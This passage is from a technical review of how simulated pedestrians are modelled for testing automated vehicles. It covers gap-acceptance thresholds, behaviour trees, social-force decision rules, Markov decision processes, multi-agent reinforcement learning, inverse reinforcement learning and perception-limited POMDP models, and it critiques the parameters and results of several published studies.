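The time gap falls from 1.65 s to about 1.27 s, when the car is moving at 4.7 m/s, and then rises, reaching 4.27 s when the car has slowed to about 0.7 m/s. A pedestrian who follows the gap rule with a threshold of several seconds therefore waits until the car has almost stopped, even if it has clearly been braking. Many real people would take the braking as a sign that the driver is giving way, but the rule uses only distance and speed.

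The episode is still a real interaction, because the car brakes for the approaching pedestrian, who then starts to cross because it is braking. It also shows a drawback of cautious driving, since the car stops for someone who would have let it pass.

### Three vehicle controllers

Yang and colleagues then used the pedestrian to compare three ways of controlling the car's speed. Velocity keeping holds the desired speed and ignores the pedestrian. Obstacle avoidance does the same until the pedestrian's predicted path enters the lane, and then brakes at the rate needed to stop in time. Model predictive control chooses the sequence of future control inputs that keeps the car closest to the desired speed with the least effort while staying 3 m from the pedestrian's predicted position.

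The car started at one of six distances, from 11.5 to 36.5 m, and one of five speeds, from 2 to 10 m/s. These 30 starting conditions cover initial gaps from 1.15 s to more than 18 s. The experiment ran each controller 200 times in each condition, for a total of 18,000 runs. The published results are mainly for cars that started 21.5 m away, and results for the other distances followed a similar pattern.

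Velocity keeping led to collisions in some runs at the higher speeds. When the pedestrian went first, obstacle avoidance generally kept the car further from the pedestrian than the other two controllers did. When the threshold was longer than the initial gap, the pedestrian mostly waited. Those runs are of little use for judging a controller's safety, because the closest distance was just the distance between the road edge and the side of the passing car.

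Velocity keeping gave the highest average speed. Of the two controllers that react, obstacle avoidance was faster at high desired speeds and model predictive control was faster at low ones. Model predictive control was also generally smoother. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the three at low speeds, where it has more time to plan.

The simulation is a modest test of driving software because the car and pedestrian know each other's exact position and speed, the car cannot steer, and nobody else is on the road. The controllers still perform differently in it, and how much time a car loses depends on how the pedestrian responds to its braking.

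### The printed threshold

The number of dangerous encounters in such a test depends heavily on the distribution of thresholds. Yang and colleagues draw them from a normal distribution, and their parameter table lists a mean of 2.5 s and a standard deviation of 4.0 s. If those figures are right, about 27% of pedestrians have a negative threshold. Since the gap to an approaching car is always positive, these pedestrians accept any gap and walk out as soon as they reach the waiting area. If 4.0 is instead the variance, the standard deviation is 2.0 s and the share is about 11%.

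Neither the paper nor the project report, which reprints the same values, mentions cutting the distribution off at zero, but there are good reasons to doubt that the simulation used the distribution as printed.

Yang and colleagues appear to have swapped the mean and variance of the gaps that pedestrians accept. They cite *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2019) for their parameter values, but that paper has the same two numbers the other way round, with a mean accepted gap of 4.0 s and a variance of 2.5. Both papers take their gap statistics from a field study, *A simulation model for non-signalized pedestrian crosswalks* (Feliciani, Crociani and colleagues, 2017), which draws on the same Milan video as Gorrini and colleagues. Gorrini and colleagues found that people crossing alone in that video accepted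 gaps of 3.98 s on average, with a standard deviation of 2.55 s. These figures are close to 4.0 and 2.5, so Kapania and colleagues seem to have labelled a standard deviation as a variance.

The table below shows how much the readings differ. The percentages are calculated from the normal distribution, without a cut-off.

| Reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Threshold below 0 s | Threshold below 1 s |
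|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, as printed | 2.5 s | 4.0 s | 27% | 35% |
| Yang and colleagues, if 4.0 is a variance | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | 11% | 23% |
| Kapania and colleagues, as printed | 4.0 s | 1.6 s | 0.6% | 3% |
| Kapania and colleagues, if 2.5 is a standard deviation | 4.0 s | 2.5 s | 5% | 12% |

The published graphs also support this. Hejase and colleagues reprint graphs of the results against the threshold, with axes labelled 0, 5 and 10 s. Two hundred draws from the printed distribution would include about six values below −5 s, and a graph that showed them would need a label at −5 s. Unless somebody cropped the graphs, the simulation probably used other values or discarded the negative ones.

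Discarding negative draws would also make the pedestrians realistic, because it would raise the mean threshold to about 4.3 s and lower the standard deviation to about 2.9 s, close to the Milan figures. Only the distribution as printed, with no cut-off, produces many pedestrians who ignore the car. The code is public in *Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction (VPI) in Crossing Scenarios* (Yang, 2020) and runs from simulate.py. Anyone who reuses the model should check how that script draws the threshold before trusting a collision rate.

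Whether a test uses the printed or the swapped values can change its results a lot. A car that starts 21.5 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s and never brakes reaches it in 2.15 s. The pedestrian takes about a second to reach the waiting area, which leaves a gap of roughly 1 s, so only people with thresholds below that step out. They make up 35% of pedestrians with the printed values and 12% with the swapped ones, so the number of near misses and collisions differs about threefold. The ranking of the controllers is less affected, because Yang and colleagues plot their results for each threshold separately.

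A mean of 2.5 s would also be low compared with the gaps people accept. Feliciani and colleagues put typical accepted gaps in earlier research at 4 to 6 s. *Wait or cross?*, a 2026 study of gaps between automated trucks, tabulates more recent measurements. It lists a critical gap of 5.12 s at a marked crosswalk in Virginia, from video of 153 pedestrians. In virtual reality the critical gap is 7 s, with people waiting longer and choosing larger gaps. In another virtual-reality experiment, 48 participants in Puerto Rico accepted gaps of 4.5 s on average.

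The gap a pedestrian accepts may be longer than their threshold, which is the shortest gap they would accept. Somebody who crosses in a 6 s gap might have accepted 3 s, so using accepted gaps as thresholds makes the simulated pedestrians too cautious. The Milan figures may instead make them too bold. Cars there averaged only about 16.5 km/h and pedestrians waited only 1.3 s on average, so some of the short gaps may have been in front of drivers who were already slowing down.

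### Behaviour trees for scripted tests

Larter and colleagues built their model for scenario-based testing, in which engineers specify a situation and test the driving software in it. The model has three layers. The top layer selects a manoeuvre, such as entering a crosswalk or waiting at it. The middle layer converts the manoeuvre into a waypoint, a direction and a desired speed. The bottom layer, a social force model, moves the pedestrian accordingly and makes immediate adjustments to avoid people and vehicles.

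The top layer is a behaviour tree, a branching list of conditions and manoeuvres that the program runs through at every time step. At some branch points the program continues only while every condition holds, and at others it tries the alternatives in order until one succeeds. In the simplest example, the program checks whether the crossing light is green. If it is, the pedestrian enters the crosswalk. If not, the program moves to the next alternative, which is to wait.

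Engineers can replace one branch without changing the rest of the tree. Larter and colleagues provide three versions of the branch for entering a crosswalk. A pedestrian with low aggressiveness enters on green or if there is no signal. One with medium aggressiveness also enters on yellow if there is time to finish crossing before red. One with high aggressiveness ignores the signal but waits if a vehicle makes crossing dangerous. The levels therefore differ mainly in how pedestrians respond to signals, and a tester who wants pedestrians with different gap thresholds at a crossing without signals has to add those thresholds.

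The most direct use of this control is a forced collision. The tester names a vehicle, and the pedestrian keeps adjusting speed to reach the point where their paths cross at the same time as the vehicle. If the pedestrian's speed were fixed beforehand, the tester would have to retime the walk for every new approach speed. The simulated pedestrian always has the car's exact distance and speed and slows down when the car does, so the car can avoid the collision only by stopping short of the crossing point or by passing it before the pedestrian could get there at a run. This is useful for creating an emergency, but the collision rate in such a test does not indicate how often people would be hit in traffic. An adversarial jaywalker, a test agent meant to cause a collision, can combine phases and forces in much the same way.

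To check realism, Larter and colleagues used drone recordings of a busy signalised intersection and of a crosswalk without signals at a university, both in Ontario. They replaced one recorded pedestrian at a time with a simulated one that had the same starting point, final position and average speed. Everyone else moved as recorded.

At the intersection, the simulated pedestrians chose the same crosswalk as the real ones in all 253 cases. When the light was red or yellow, they made the same choice to go or wait in 145 of 148 cases (98%). In the other three, the real person waited through most of a red light, then went once no more turning cars were in the way. The simulated pedestrians were an average of 2.23 m from the recorded positions at the intersection, where walks averaged 67 s, and 1.36 m at the university crosswalk. Points moving at constant speed along hand-picked straight lines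 at the intersection were 5.45 m off on average, although they matched the shape of the recorded paths slightly better than the model did.

These figures make the model look better than it is. Larter and colleagues searched by hand for the parameter values that best matched each pedestrian, so the test measures how well the model can be adjusted to a person whose behaviour is already known. They also drew up the catalogue of manoeuvres and conditions while reproducing the pedestrians in these recordings. Both decisions they scored are made at signalised intersections, so the 98% includes no case of a person judging a gap at a crossing without lights, the decision that matters most in the tests discussed here.

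### A decision that interrupts the forces

In the crossing model by Yang and colleagues, the pedestrian first decides whether to cross, and the vehicle force acts only once the pedestrian is in the road. Prédhumeau and colleagues reverse this order in their model of shared spaces, such as squares and car parks without kerbs or marked lanes. Ordinary social forces steer pedestrians until they are about to come too close to the vehicle, and then a decision takes over.

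The program extends the vehicle's path at its current speed and the pedestrian's path at the preferred speed. If the two will come within a danger distance of each other in the next 5 s, it selects an action by the following rules:

- If the vehicle is coming from the front or from behind, within 25° of the pedestrian's line of travel, the pedestrian turns sharply aside.
- If it is coming from the side and the pedestrian will clearly arrive first, the pedestrian runs, at two to three times the preferred speed.
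- If it is coming from the side and will clearly arrive first, the pedestrian stops.
- If the order is unclear, the pedestrian hesitates. One who has already stopped steps back, one who is already running carries on, and one who has done neither runs or stops at random.

The program works out whether the pedestrian or the vehicle will pass first from changes in the direction in which the pedestrian sees the vehicle. If that direction stays constant, the two will meet. If the vehicle moves towards the pedestrian's shoulder, the pedestrian will pass first, and if it moves towards the pedestrian's line of travel, the vehicle will. Changes slower than 0.1 radians (about 6°) per second count as unclear.

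The action then overrides the forces. For a stop, the program reverses the driving force until the pedestrian has halted. For a run, it replaces the driving force with a stronger one in the current direction. In both cases it switches off the ordinary repulsion so that a nearby person cannot divert the pedestrian from the chosen action. The pedestrian keeps to the decision until clear of a wider risk zone, which prevents rapid switching between running and stopping.

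Prédhumeau and colleagues calibrated the decision rules on the CITR experiments, each with eight pedestrians and a golf cart. They tried 486 combinations of values for five parameters on 12 of the 16 recorded scenarios. On the other four scenarios, kept for validation, they compared the full model with their social force model alone, over a prediction time of 5 s.

The decision layer did not significantly improve the pedestrian's final position, speed or direction. It did improve the closest distance between pedestrian and vehicle, and this improvement was significant when the vehicle came from the front or the side, but not from behind. Collisions fell from 2.19% of simulated pedestrians to 0.16%, or from fourteen collisions to one over eight pedestrians, four scenarios and 20 repetitions.

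The first result does not necessarily mean that the decision layer failed, because position error is a poor measure of decisions, as Prédhumeau and colleagues explain. In the same situation, one real pedestrian may run in front of a car and another may stop. If the recorded person stopped, a simulated person who walks into the car scores better than one who runs across safely, because the first ends up nearer to the recorded position. The researchers therefore also compared behaviour. On the DUT campus recordings, their forces alone reproduced people speeding up, slowing down and stepping back, but not people running across or coming to a clean stop. Forces alone also bent the paths of people crossing from the side, whereas real pedestrians mostly kept straight and changed speed.

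The model did best on closest distance, but that accuracy transferred poorly to new data. When it was tested without recalibration on a third set of recordings, made in Nantes with a full-size car, its average position error rose from 0.89 m to 1.21 m, while its error in closest distance rose from 0.71 m to 1.93 m. Prédhumeau and colleagues suggest that people may keep different distances in France, or from a larger vehicle. Incomplete sensor data, which left some pedestrians and parked cars out of the simulation, may also have contributed. This is a serious weakness for testing, because an error of nearly 2 m can make a near miss appear in simulation as a comfortable pass.

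The model would also need changes to suit ordinary roads, because its pedestrians notice a vehicle only within 10 m. At the 2.5 to 4.5 m/s that Prédhumeau and colleagues assume for the vehicle, pedestrians have at least 2.2 s of warning, but a car at 10 m/s would leave them only 1 s.

### The price of explicit rules

The main advantage of explicit rules is the control they give a tester. The tester can run the software with a threshold of 2 s, then change only the threshold to 3 s and run it again. Runs are also easy to repeat. In the crossing model by Yang and colleagues, only the desired speed and the threshold are random, so a tester who fixes both can test the next version of the software with the same pedestrian. The behaviour tree has no random elements. The model by Prédhumeau and colleagues has several, including the choice to run or stop, and a tester would have to record them to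 repeat a run.

When a run ends in a collision, the rules also explain why the pedestrian stepped into the road. An engineer can see that a pedestrian with a threshold of 0.8 s stepped out at a gap of 1.1 s, and ask whether such a person is a fair test. Prédhumeau and colleagues consider this kind of explanation necessary for judging realism.

Omissions from the rules are harder to notice, because the simulated pedestrian behaves sensibly without them. Larter and colleagues note that, in their model, pedestrians and drivers do not communicate by gesture or by changes of speed, nobody misjudges a distance, and age makes no difference. A fixed threshold also leaves out people who lose patience as they wait. Larter and colleagues suggest a tree in which the chance of crossing on red grows with the waiting time, but did not build it.

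Being in a group also affects a pedestrian's decision to cross. In the model by Prédhumeau and colleagues, the members of a group decide jointly, and all run or all stop. When Gorrini and colleagues tracked pairs in Milan, one person decided first and the other followed about 0.7 s later. A car moving at 10 m/s covers 7 m in that time, so software that has responded correctly to the first pedestrian may still have to respond to the second. Neither the five-phase model, which has a single pedestrian, nor a rule that moves the whole group at once can be used to test this case.

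Modellers can add a rule for each omission, but Larter and colleagues warn that adding manoeuvres and conditions also raises the risk of wrong or dangerous decisions. Each new rule needs its own threshold, and the recordings available for setting it contain few of the rare encounters that the test is meant to cover.

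## How a Markov decision process represents a crossing

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the modeller specifies what the pedestrian wants and a program works out the behaviour, so the modeller does not have to write explicit rules for each situation. For example, the gap at which someone steps off the kerb follows from how much they dislike waiting and how much they fear the car, rather than from a separate threshold.

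Hsu (2019), in *Vehicle-Pedestrian Implicit Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Plans*, gives the standard definition, which has five parts. For a person at a kerb they are:

- **States.** A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's distance and speed and the pedestrian's position.
- **Actions.** The pedestrian chooses an action a, here going or waiting.
- **Transition probabilities.** T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It depends on nothing that happened earlier.
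- **Rewards.** R(s, a) is a number earned for taking action a in state s. Reaching the far side earns a positive reward, while a collision or a second of waiting earns a negative one.
- **Discount factor.** γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. A reward that comes n steps from now counts γⁿ times its full amount.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. To find it, a program calculates the value V of each state, which is the best total that the pedestrian can expect from there on:

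V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states. Since V appears on both sides, the program can start with rough guesses and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. If there are too many states to list, or nobody knows the transition probabilities, reinforcement learning can estimate the values by trial and error in a simulator.

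### A choice worked out by hand

Suppose that a successful crossing earns 10 points, a collision costs 100 and each second of waiting costs 1. A car is 4 s away. If the person goes now, there is a 5% chance of a collision. If the person waits, the car has passed after 5 s and the road is clear. Leaving out the discount, and the walk itself, which takes the same time either way, the two choices are worth

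going: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

waiting: 10 − 5 × 1 = 5

so the person waits. If each second of waiting costs 1.5 points, waiting is worth only 2.5 and the person goes. The two choices are equal at 1.1 points per second. Two simulated people can therefore stand at the same kerb, see the same car and do opposite things because one is in more of a hurry.

The same calculation makes the pedestrian respond to the car without a rule about yielding. If the car brakes, the chance of a collision falls to 2%, but the car takes 8 s to pass. With the original penalty of 1 point per second of waiting, going is now worth 7.8 points and waiting 2, so the pedestrian sets off.

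The discount factor also affects the choice. At 0.9 per second, waiting for the car to pass at full speed is worth only about 1.8, because the 10 points arrive 5 s late. The pedestrian therefore crosses without waiting, even at the lower waiting penalty. A modeller may choose a discount factor to keep training stable, but it also sets how impatient the pedestrian is.

### Whose decision problem it is

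Researchers use MDPs for three different purposes around a crossing, and the decision maker differs each time.

| Decision maker | Typical actions | What earns reward | Role of the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | Speeds or accelerations | Getting through quickly without a collision | Part of the transition probabilities |
| Pedestrian | Going or waiting | Crossing quickly without a collision | Chooses for themselves |
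| Tester's search program | When the pedestrian steps out, and how fast | Causing a collision | Does what the search dictates |

The literature often treats these together. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, in *A Literature Review on Techniques for Describing and Modelling the Interaction*, for example, discuss automatic braking systems and models of pedestrian behaviour under one heading. Anyone looking for a simulated pedestrian to use in tests has to separate them. A paper about the vehicle's planning problem may model the pedestrian only crudely, as something for the vehicle to plan around. In a tester's search, such as adaptive stress testing, the pedestrian steps out because the search is looking for crashes, so this isn't evidence that a real pedestrian would do the same.

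### A car that plans around two kinds of pedestrian

Hsu's own MDP belongs to the first kind. The car is the decision maker at a crossing without signals, and the transition probabilities describe how the pedestrian moves. The state consists of the pedestrian's position in 0.5 m cells, the pedestrian's speed, and the car's position in 1.5 m cells. The car's possible actions are driving at 10 m/s, driving at 5 m/s and stopping.

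Hsu derived the transition probabilities by simulating walks at fixed speeds and converting the time spent in each cell into a probability of moving to the next. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.28 m in a 0.2 s step, so they reach the next cell in slightly more than half of the steps.

Hsu supplied a reckless pedestrian and a cautious one. The reckless pedestrian always tries to go first. Within 2 m of the crossing, this pedestrian compares the car's time of arrival with the time needed to finish crossing. If the car will arrive more than 2 s after the pedestrian finishes, the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s. If this margin, x seconds, is smaller, the speed is 2.5 × e^(−0.289x), which gives 1.9 m/s at a margin of 1 s and 2.5 m/s at zero. The cautious pedestrian stops at the kerb unless walking at 1.4 m/s would complete the crossing before the car arrives. Both pedestrians follow formulas,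 much like the gap rules described earlier, rather than maximising a reward, and a tester could use them without the MDP.

The car loses 1,000 points if it is on the crosswalk at the same time as the pedestrian. Otherwise it earns 10 points for each step at high speed and 5 at low speed, and loses 10 for each step at a standstill. Hsu solved the MDP once for the reckless pedestrian and once for the cautious one, then ran both policies against those two pedestrians and four others who walked at constant speeds.

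A car that expected a reckless pedestrian slowed down early and gently, while a car that expected a cautious one relied on the person to stop and had to brake hard when a pedestrian kept walking at 1.4 m/s. Neither policy led to a collision, but both got stuck when the pedestrian was cautious, because the car and the pedestrian each stopped for the other. The cars finished these runs with totals of −695 and −725 points, so each must have stood still for at least 70 steps.

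Discounting may help explain why a car would wait so long. For instance, at a discount factor of 0.95 per step, an endless wait at −10 points per step totals only −200, so a large enough chance of losing 1,000 points makes waiting the better choice. When Hsu cut the collision penalty to 160 points, the standoff disappeared, but cars following either policy then drove onto the crosswalk while the reckless pedestrian was on it. The policy's performance is limited by how accurately it estimates the type of pedestrian at the kerb, which Hsu points out the car cannot observe beforehand.

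### A pedestrian that learns when to walk

*Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Trumpp, Bayerlein and Gesbert, 2021) compares a scripted pedestrian with one that makes its own decisions. The simulation has one car and one pedestrian at an unmarked crosswalk on a two-lane street. The car starts at 30 to 50 km/h, 1 to 5 s from the crosswalk, and learns when to brake and accelerate.

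The scripted pedestrian starts to walk if the time to collision is at least 3 s, or once the car is 4 m past, and then keeps going. The learning pedestrian can also walk or wait, but has to learn when to do each. Its state includes the time to collision, the car's speed and acceleration, the relative position of the car and pedestrian, the remaining distance and the width of the street. Because the state includes the car's acceleration, this pedestrian can respond to braking immediately, whereas a pedestrian following the gap rule of Yang and colleagues responds only when the braking has lengthened the gap.

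The learning pedestrian loses 0.01 points for every 0.1 s and 10 points for a collision, so the penalty for a collision equals that for 100 s of waiting. The car and the pedestrian each use a neural network to estimate the value of every action in the current state. They begin with random actions and correct their estimates from the rewards they receive over 8,000 encounters. Two learners form a Markov game rather than a Markov decision process, because the consequences of one learner's actions depend on the other's changing policy. Trumpp and colleagues simplify this by training each learner as if the other were part of its surroundings.

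They then made the pedestrian's perception progressively less reliable, multiplying what it observes by a random error with a standard deviation of up to 50%, while the car's error stayed at 5%. Noise makes the scripted pedestrian bolder because a single time-to-collision reading of 3 s or more is enough to send it into the road. With an error of 50% and a true time to collision of 2 s, about one reading in six is that high.

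When the pedestrian's perception error was 0% or 10%, the car had no collisions with either the scripted or the learning pedestrian. With the scripted pedestrian, the collision rate peaked at 0.135% when the error was 50%, and the car's average time to get through rose from 4.7 s to 5.7 s. With the learning pedestrian, the rate peaked at 0.125% when the error was 30%, then fell as the error increased further. All these collision rates are medians of eight training runs.

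Trumpp and colleagues traced the fall in the collision rate to a change in the pedestrian's strategy. With very poor perception, the pedestrian tended to walk out recklessly and leave the car to brake. They compared this to "crosswalk chicken", an earlier researcher's name for the idea that people will cross more boldly once they know that automated vehicles always stop. A car can easily adapt to someone who nearly always walks out, so there are fewer collisions. A tester who looked only at the collision rate might think the pedestrian had become more careful.

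The two peak rates are too close to rank the pedestrians, and each car encountered only the type of pedestrian it had trained with. Trumpp and colleagues expect the car trained with a learning pedestrian to do better on real roads because it has encountered a wider range of behaviour, but they did not test this. They also leave open whether the learned behaviour resembles that of real people.

### Training a car and twelve pedestrians together

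In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car together with 12 pedestrians on a map with two intersections and six crosswalks. The pedestrians follow scripted shortest paths and learn only when to go and when to wait. Each time a pedestrian goes, a random draw determines whether they use the crosswalk or jaywalk. The probability of jaywalking is a quarter of the value of a personal trait, which ranges from 0 to 1 and which the car cannot observe. This probability averages about 13%.

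For comparison, Aryan and colleagues trained a second car with scripted pedestrians who never wait. They ran each car with each kind of pedestrian for 500 episodes of up to 50 s.

| Car | With pedestrians who never wait | With pedestrians from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with scripted pedestrians | 65% reached the goal, 20% collided | 65% reached the goal, 16% collided |
| Trained jointly | 76% reached the goal, 16% collided | 78% reached the goal, 14% collided |

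The collision rate falls from 20% to 14%, partly because the pedestrians are more careful. The car in the top row has the same software in both columns, yet its collision rate drops by 4 percentage points. The jointly trained car also does better with pedestrians it did not train with, which suggests that it learned more than its partners' habits. The 2-point difference in the bottom row could be due to chance.

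The pedestrians seem to wait because they are rewarded directly for it, though Aryan and colleagues describe the waiting as emergent, meaning that it arose from training. Pedestrians earn 2 points per metre of progress and a bonus of 0.3 points for waiting near a fast-approaching car. If they receive this bonus at every step of 0.1 s, anyone who walks at less than 1.5 m/s earns more near such a car by standing still than by walking. Walking speeds in the simulation range from 1 to 2 m/s, so this would apply to many pedestrians.

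Jaywalking accounted for 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalking crossing was about 11 times as likely to end in a collision as one on a crosswalk. The car averaged 8.1 m/s within 3 m of a jaywalker, close to its maximum of 8.3 m/s, compared with 5.4 m/s near people on crosswalks. Aryan and colleagues take this as a sign that the car did not anticipate the jaywalkers.

But removing jaywalking altogether lowered the collision rate only from 16% to 15% in that series of tests. If jaywalking had caused 62% of the collisions, the rate should have fallen by more than half, unless other collisions took their place. At the other extreme, when half of all crossings were away from the crosswalk, the rate rose to 28%.

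A car that hits someone in 14% of episodes is far from ready for the road. Aryan and colleagues present that rate as a relative improvement under deliberately difficult conditions on a single artificial map. They propose joint training as a way to generate hard scenarios, and they do not claim that real pedestrians share an objective with the car.

### Where the rewards come from

Hsu, Trumpp and colleagues, and Aryan and colleagues all set their rewards by hand, as is usual. Some researchers include more than time and collisions in the reward. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) adds the effort of walking and the car's visual looming, the growth of its image in the pedestrian's eye as it approaches. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) include a traffic norm in the reward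 by subtracting 30 points from a driver who fails to yield.

One way to judge such numbers is to calculate the highest collision risk that would be worth taking to save 5 s of waiting. The learning pedestrian of Trumpp and colleagues loses 0.5 points for waiting 5 s and 10 points for a collision, so that risk is about 5%, which is higher than any reasonable person would accept.

*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) assigns 40 points to a successful crossing, −120 to a collision and −0.02 to every 0.1 s that passes. Without discounting, these rewards justify a collision risk of only about 0.6% to avoid a 5 s wait. But the model discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. If a step lasts 0.1 s, a success that comes 5 s later counts for only 60% of its full value, and the acceptable risk rises to about 10%. The rewards alone therefore understate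 how much risk the pedestrian will accept. The effect on behaviour may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the risk climbs steeply as the gap shrinks. A large increase in acceptable risk may only slightly reduce the gap the pedestrian accepts.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from recorded behaviour, so the modeller doesn't have to guess them. It searches for rewards that would make that behaviour a sensible choice. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018), for instance, treats a recorded walk as the work of an imperfect planner whose actions are walking directions.

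People in the same situation do different things, so the method has to allow for imperfect choices. In a common version, called maximum entropy, the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value. In the kerb example, where going is worth 4.5 and waiting 5, 38% of people would go. If each second of waiting subtracts 1.5 points, 88% would go. The program adjusts the rewards until the simulated behaviour matches the recordings.

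*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that several sets of rewards can explain the same behaviour. If we know only that the person in the kerb example waited, their penalty for a second of waiting could be anything up to 1.1 points. Recordings of many people and many gaps narrow the range. They reveal least about the collision penalty, because ordinary traffic contains few close calls.

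In *Modeling pedestrian behavior in pedestrian-vehicle near misses using inverse reinforcement learning algorithms*, Nasernejad (2021) used video of a congested intersection in Shanghai to infer rewards from conflicts between pedestrians and vehicles, first for the pedestrian alone and then for both road users at once. The resulting simulations predicted the pedestrians' paths, swerves and changes of speed "with high accuracy".

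Even a good match in position is weak evidence that the program has found the right motives. *Evaluating MEDIRL* (2024) repeated a maximum-entropy study of people walking among other people, with no road to cross. The predictions were on average 1.12 m from the recorded positions. Replacing the maximum-entropy criterion with a plain squared error gave a similar average of 1.15 m, and deleting one dimension of the state reduced the error to 0.91 m.

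Rewards may also differ from place to place. *Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction Modeling Platform* (2024) inferred them from encounters between automated vehicles and pedestrians in four cities, and found the relationship most competitive in Las Vegas and least competitive in Singapore. A test agent built from recordings in one city could therefore be too assertive or too cautious for another.

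### A pedestrian without a memory

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next. A pedestrian in an MDP remembers only what the modeller has put into the state. In the kerb example, someone who has just arrived and someone who has stood there for half a minute make the same choice about the same car. The penalty for waiting doesn't change this, because neither going nor staying recovers the time already lost.

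*Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) lists waiting time and time to arrival among the factors that influence crossing. A modeller can represent impatience by recording the waiting time in the state and increasing the penalty per second as the wait grows. If the penalty rises from 1 to 1.5 points per second after 30 s, a pedestrian who refused a 4 s gap on arrival will accept an identical gap later.

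*Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* reports that a crossing model performs significantly better in continuous traffic if its pedestrians compare the collision risk of the surrounding gaps. They cannot do this if the state describes only the nearest car. A simulated pedestrian that has just rejected a 6 s gap, for example, cannot wait for another like it or see that a longer one is coming.

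The state also omits a driver's earlier signals. Hsu's state contains the car's position but not its speed, because the speed is the action. A car moving at 5 m/s may have slowed from 10 m/s to let the person cross, or it may have stopped and just set off again, and Hsu's pedestrians treat both cases alike. Trumpp and colleagues include the car's current acceleration in the state, which distinguishes the two cases only while the speed is changing.

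In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to real encounters to find out which signals matter. At marked crossings, time gaps, changes in acceleration and pauses by the pedestrian were important. Elsewhere, people relied on distance and on looking at each other. None of the three crossing models above includes gaze, and a pause that has ended affects a simulated pedestrian only if the state records it.

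Each variable added to the state makes the problem larger. Hsu's grid has 450 combinations of pedestrian and car position. Recording the waiting time in whole seconds up to a minute would raise that to 27,450, and including the pedestrian's speed would raise it further. A neural network can take the waiting time as one more input, but training then has to include enough long waits for the simulated pedestrian to learn what to do in them.

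A variable added to the state must also keep its value long enough to affect later steps. The follow-up model by Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues, in *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, includes whether the pedestrian intends to go first, which the car can only infer. When a reckless pedestrian faces a small gap, the probability of intending to go first at the next step is 0.30 if they already intended to and 0.26 if they did not. These values are so close that the pedestrian decides almost afresh at every step. Hsu and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves and say that psychological experiments could provide more precise ones.

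## How limits on perception and movement are built into the decision model

Most of the decision models described so far give the pedestrian the car's exact position and speed. A real person has to judge both by eye, and needs a moment to start or stop walking. To account for the visual judgement, modellers turn the Markov decision process into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards stay the same, but the pedestrian receives only observations, such as an inaccurate reading of the car's distance. The pedestrian uses these observations to form a belief about the state, and the policy chooses an action based on that belief.

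Uncertainty alone can reverse a decision. In the earlier worked example, a person who lost 1.5 points per second of waiting crossed in front of a car 4 s away, because going was worth 4.5 points and waiting 2.5. Suppose this person now thinks there is a 20% chance that the car is only 2 s away, in which case half of all attempts would end in a collision. The two choices are then worth

going: 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100) = −5.4

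waiting: 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5.5 = 3.1

so the person waits, even though the car is probably far enough away. (The 5.5 applies to the nearer car, which has passed after 3 s.) Waiting also allows another look at the car, a benefit that this calculation leaves out.

Computational rationality is the theory that people choose about as well as their senses, minds and bodies allow. The modeller specifies the limits and the rewards, and reinforcement learning searches for the best policy within those limits. The theory does not require that people learn to cross as the program does, through thousands of simulated attempts. In the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang (2026) cautions that the theory best suits goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour driven by emotions, social conventions or simple rules of thumb may need other assumptions.

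### The Leeds models

The thesis grew out of a series of models by Yueyang Wang, Gustav Markkula and others at Leeds. *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest, in which a pedestrian waits at a zebra crossing while one car approaches at constant speed. Every tenth of a second, the pedestrian either starts crossing or keeps waiting.

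This pedestrian judges the car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. The angle has a random error of constant size σ, following COMMOTIONS, an earlier Leeds model that combined several psychological theories. For an eye 1.6 m above the ground and a car d metres along the road, the standard deviation of the distance reading is

distance error = d × (1 − 1.6 / (d × tan(arctan(1.6/d) + σ)))

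When σ is 0.01 radians (about 0.6°), the error is 0.6 m for a car 10 m away and 4.7 m for a car 30 m away, because the same change in angle corresponds to a much larger distance when the car is farther away.

A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, combines these readings into the pedestrian's belief, which is an estimate of the car's position and speed with a measure of how uncertain each one is. At each step, the filter predicts the car's new position from the previous estimate and then shifts the prediction towards the latest reading. The shift is larger when the reading is more reliable.

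Without visual noise, the simulated pedestrian set off immediately in front of every car that was at least 2.3 s away. With noise, the pedestrian accepted long gaps more often than short ones and, for the same time gap, was more likely to accept it when the car was faster. People do this too. Wang and colleagues argue that it is a rational adaptation to imperfect vision, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as a bias.

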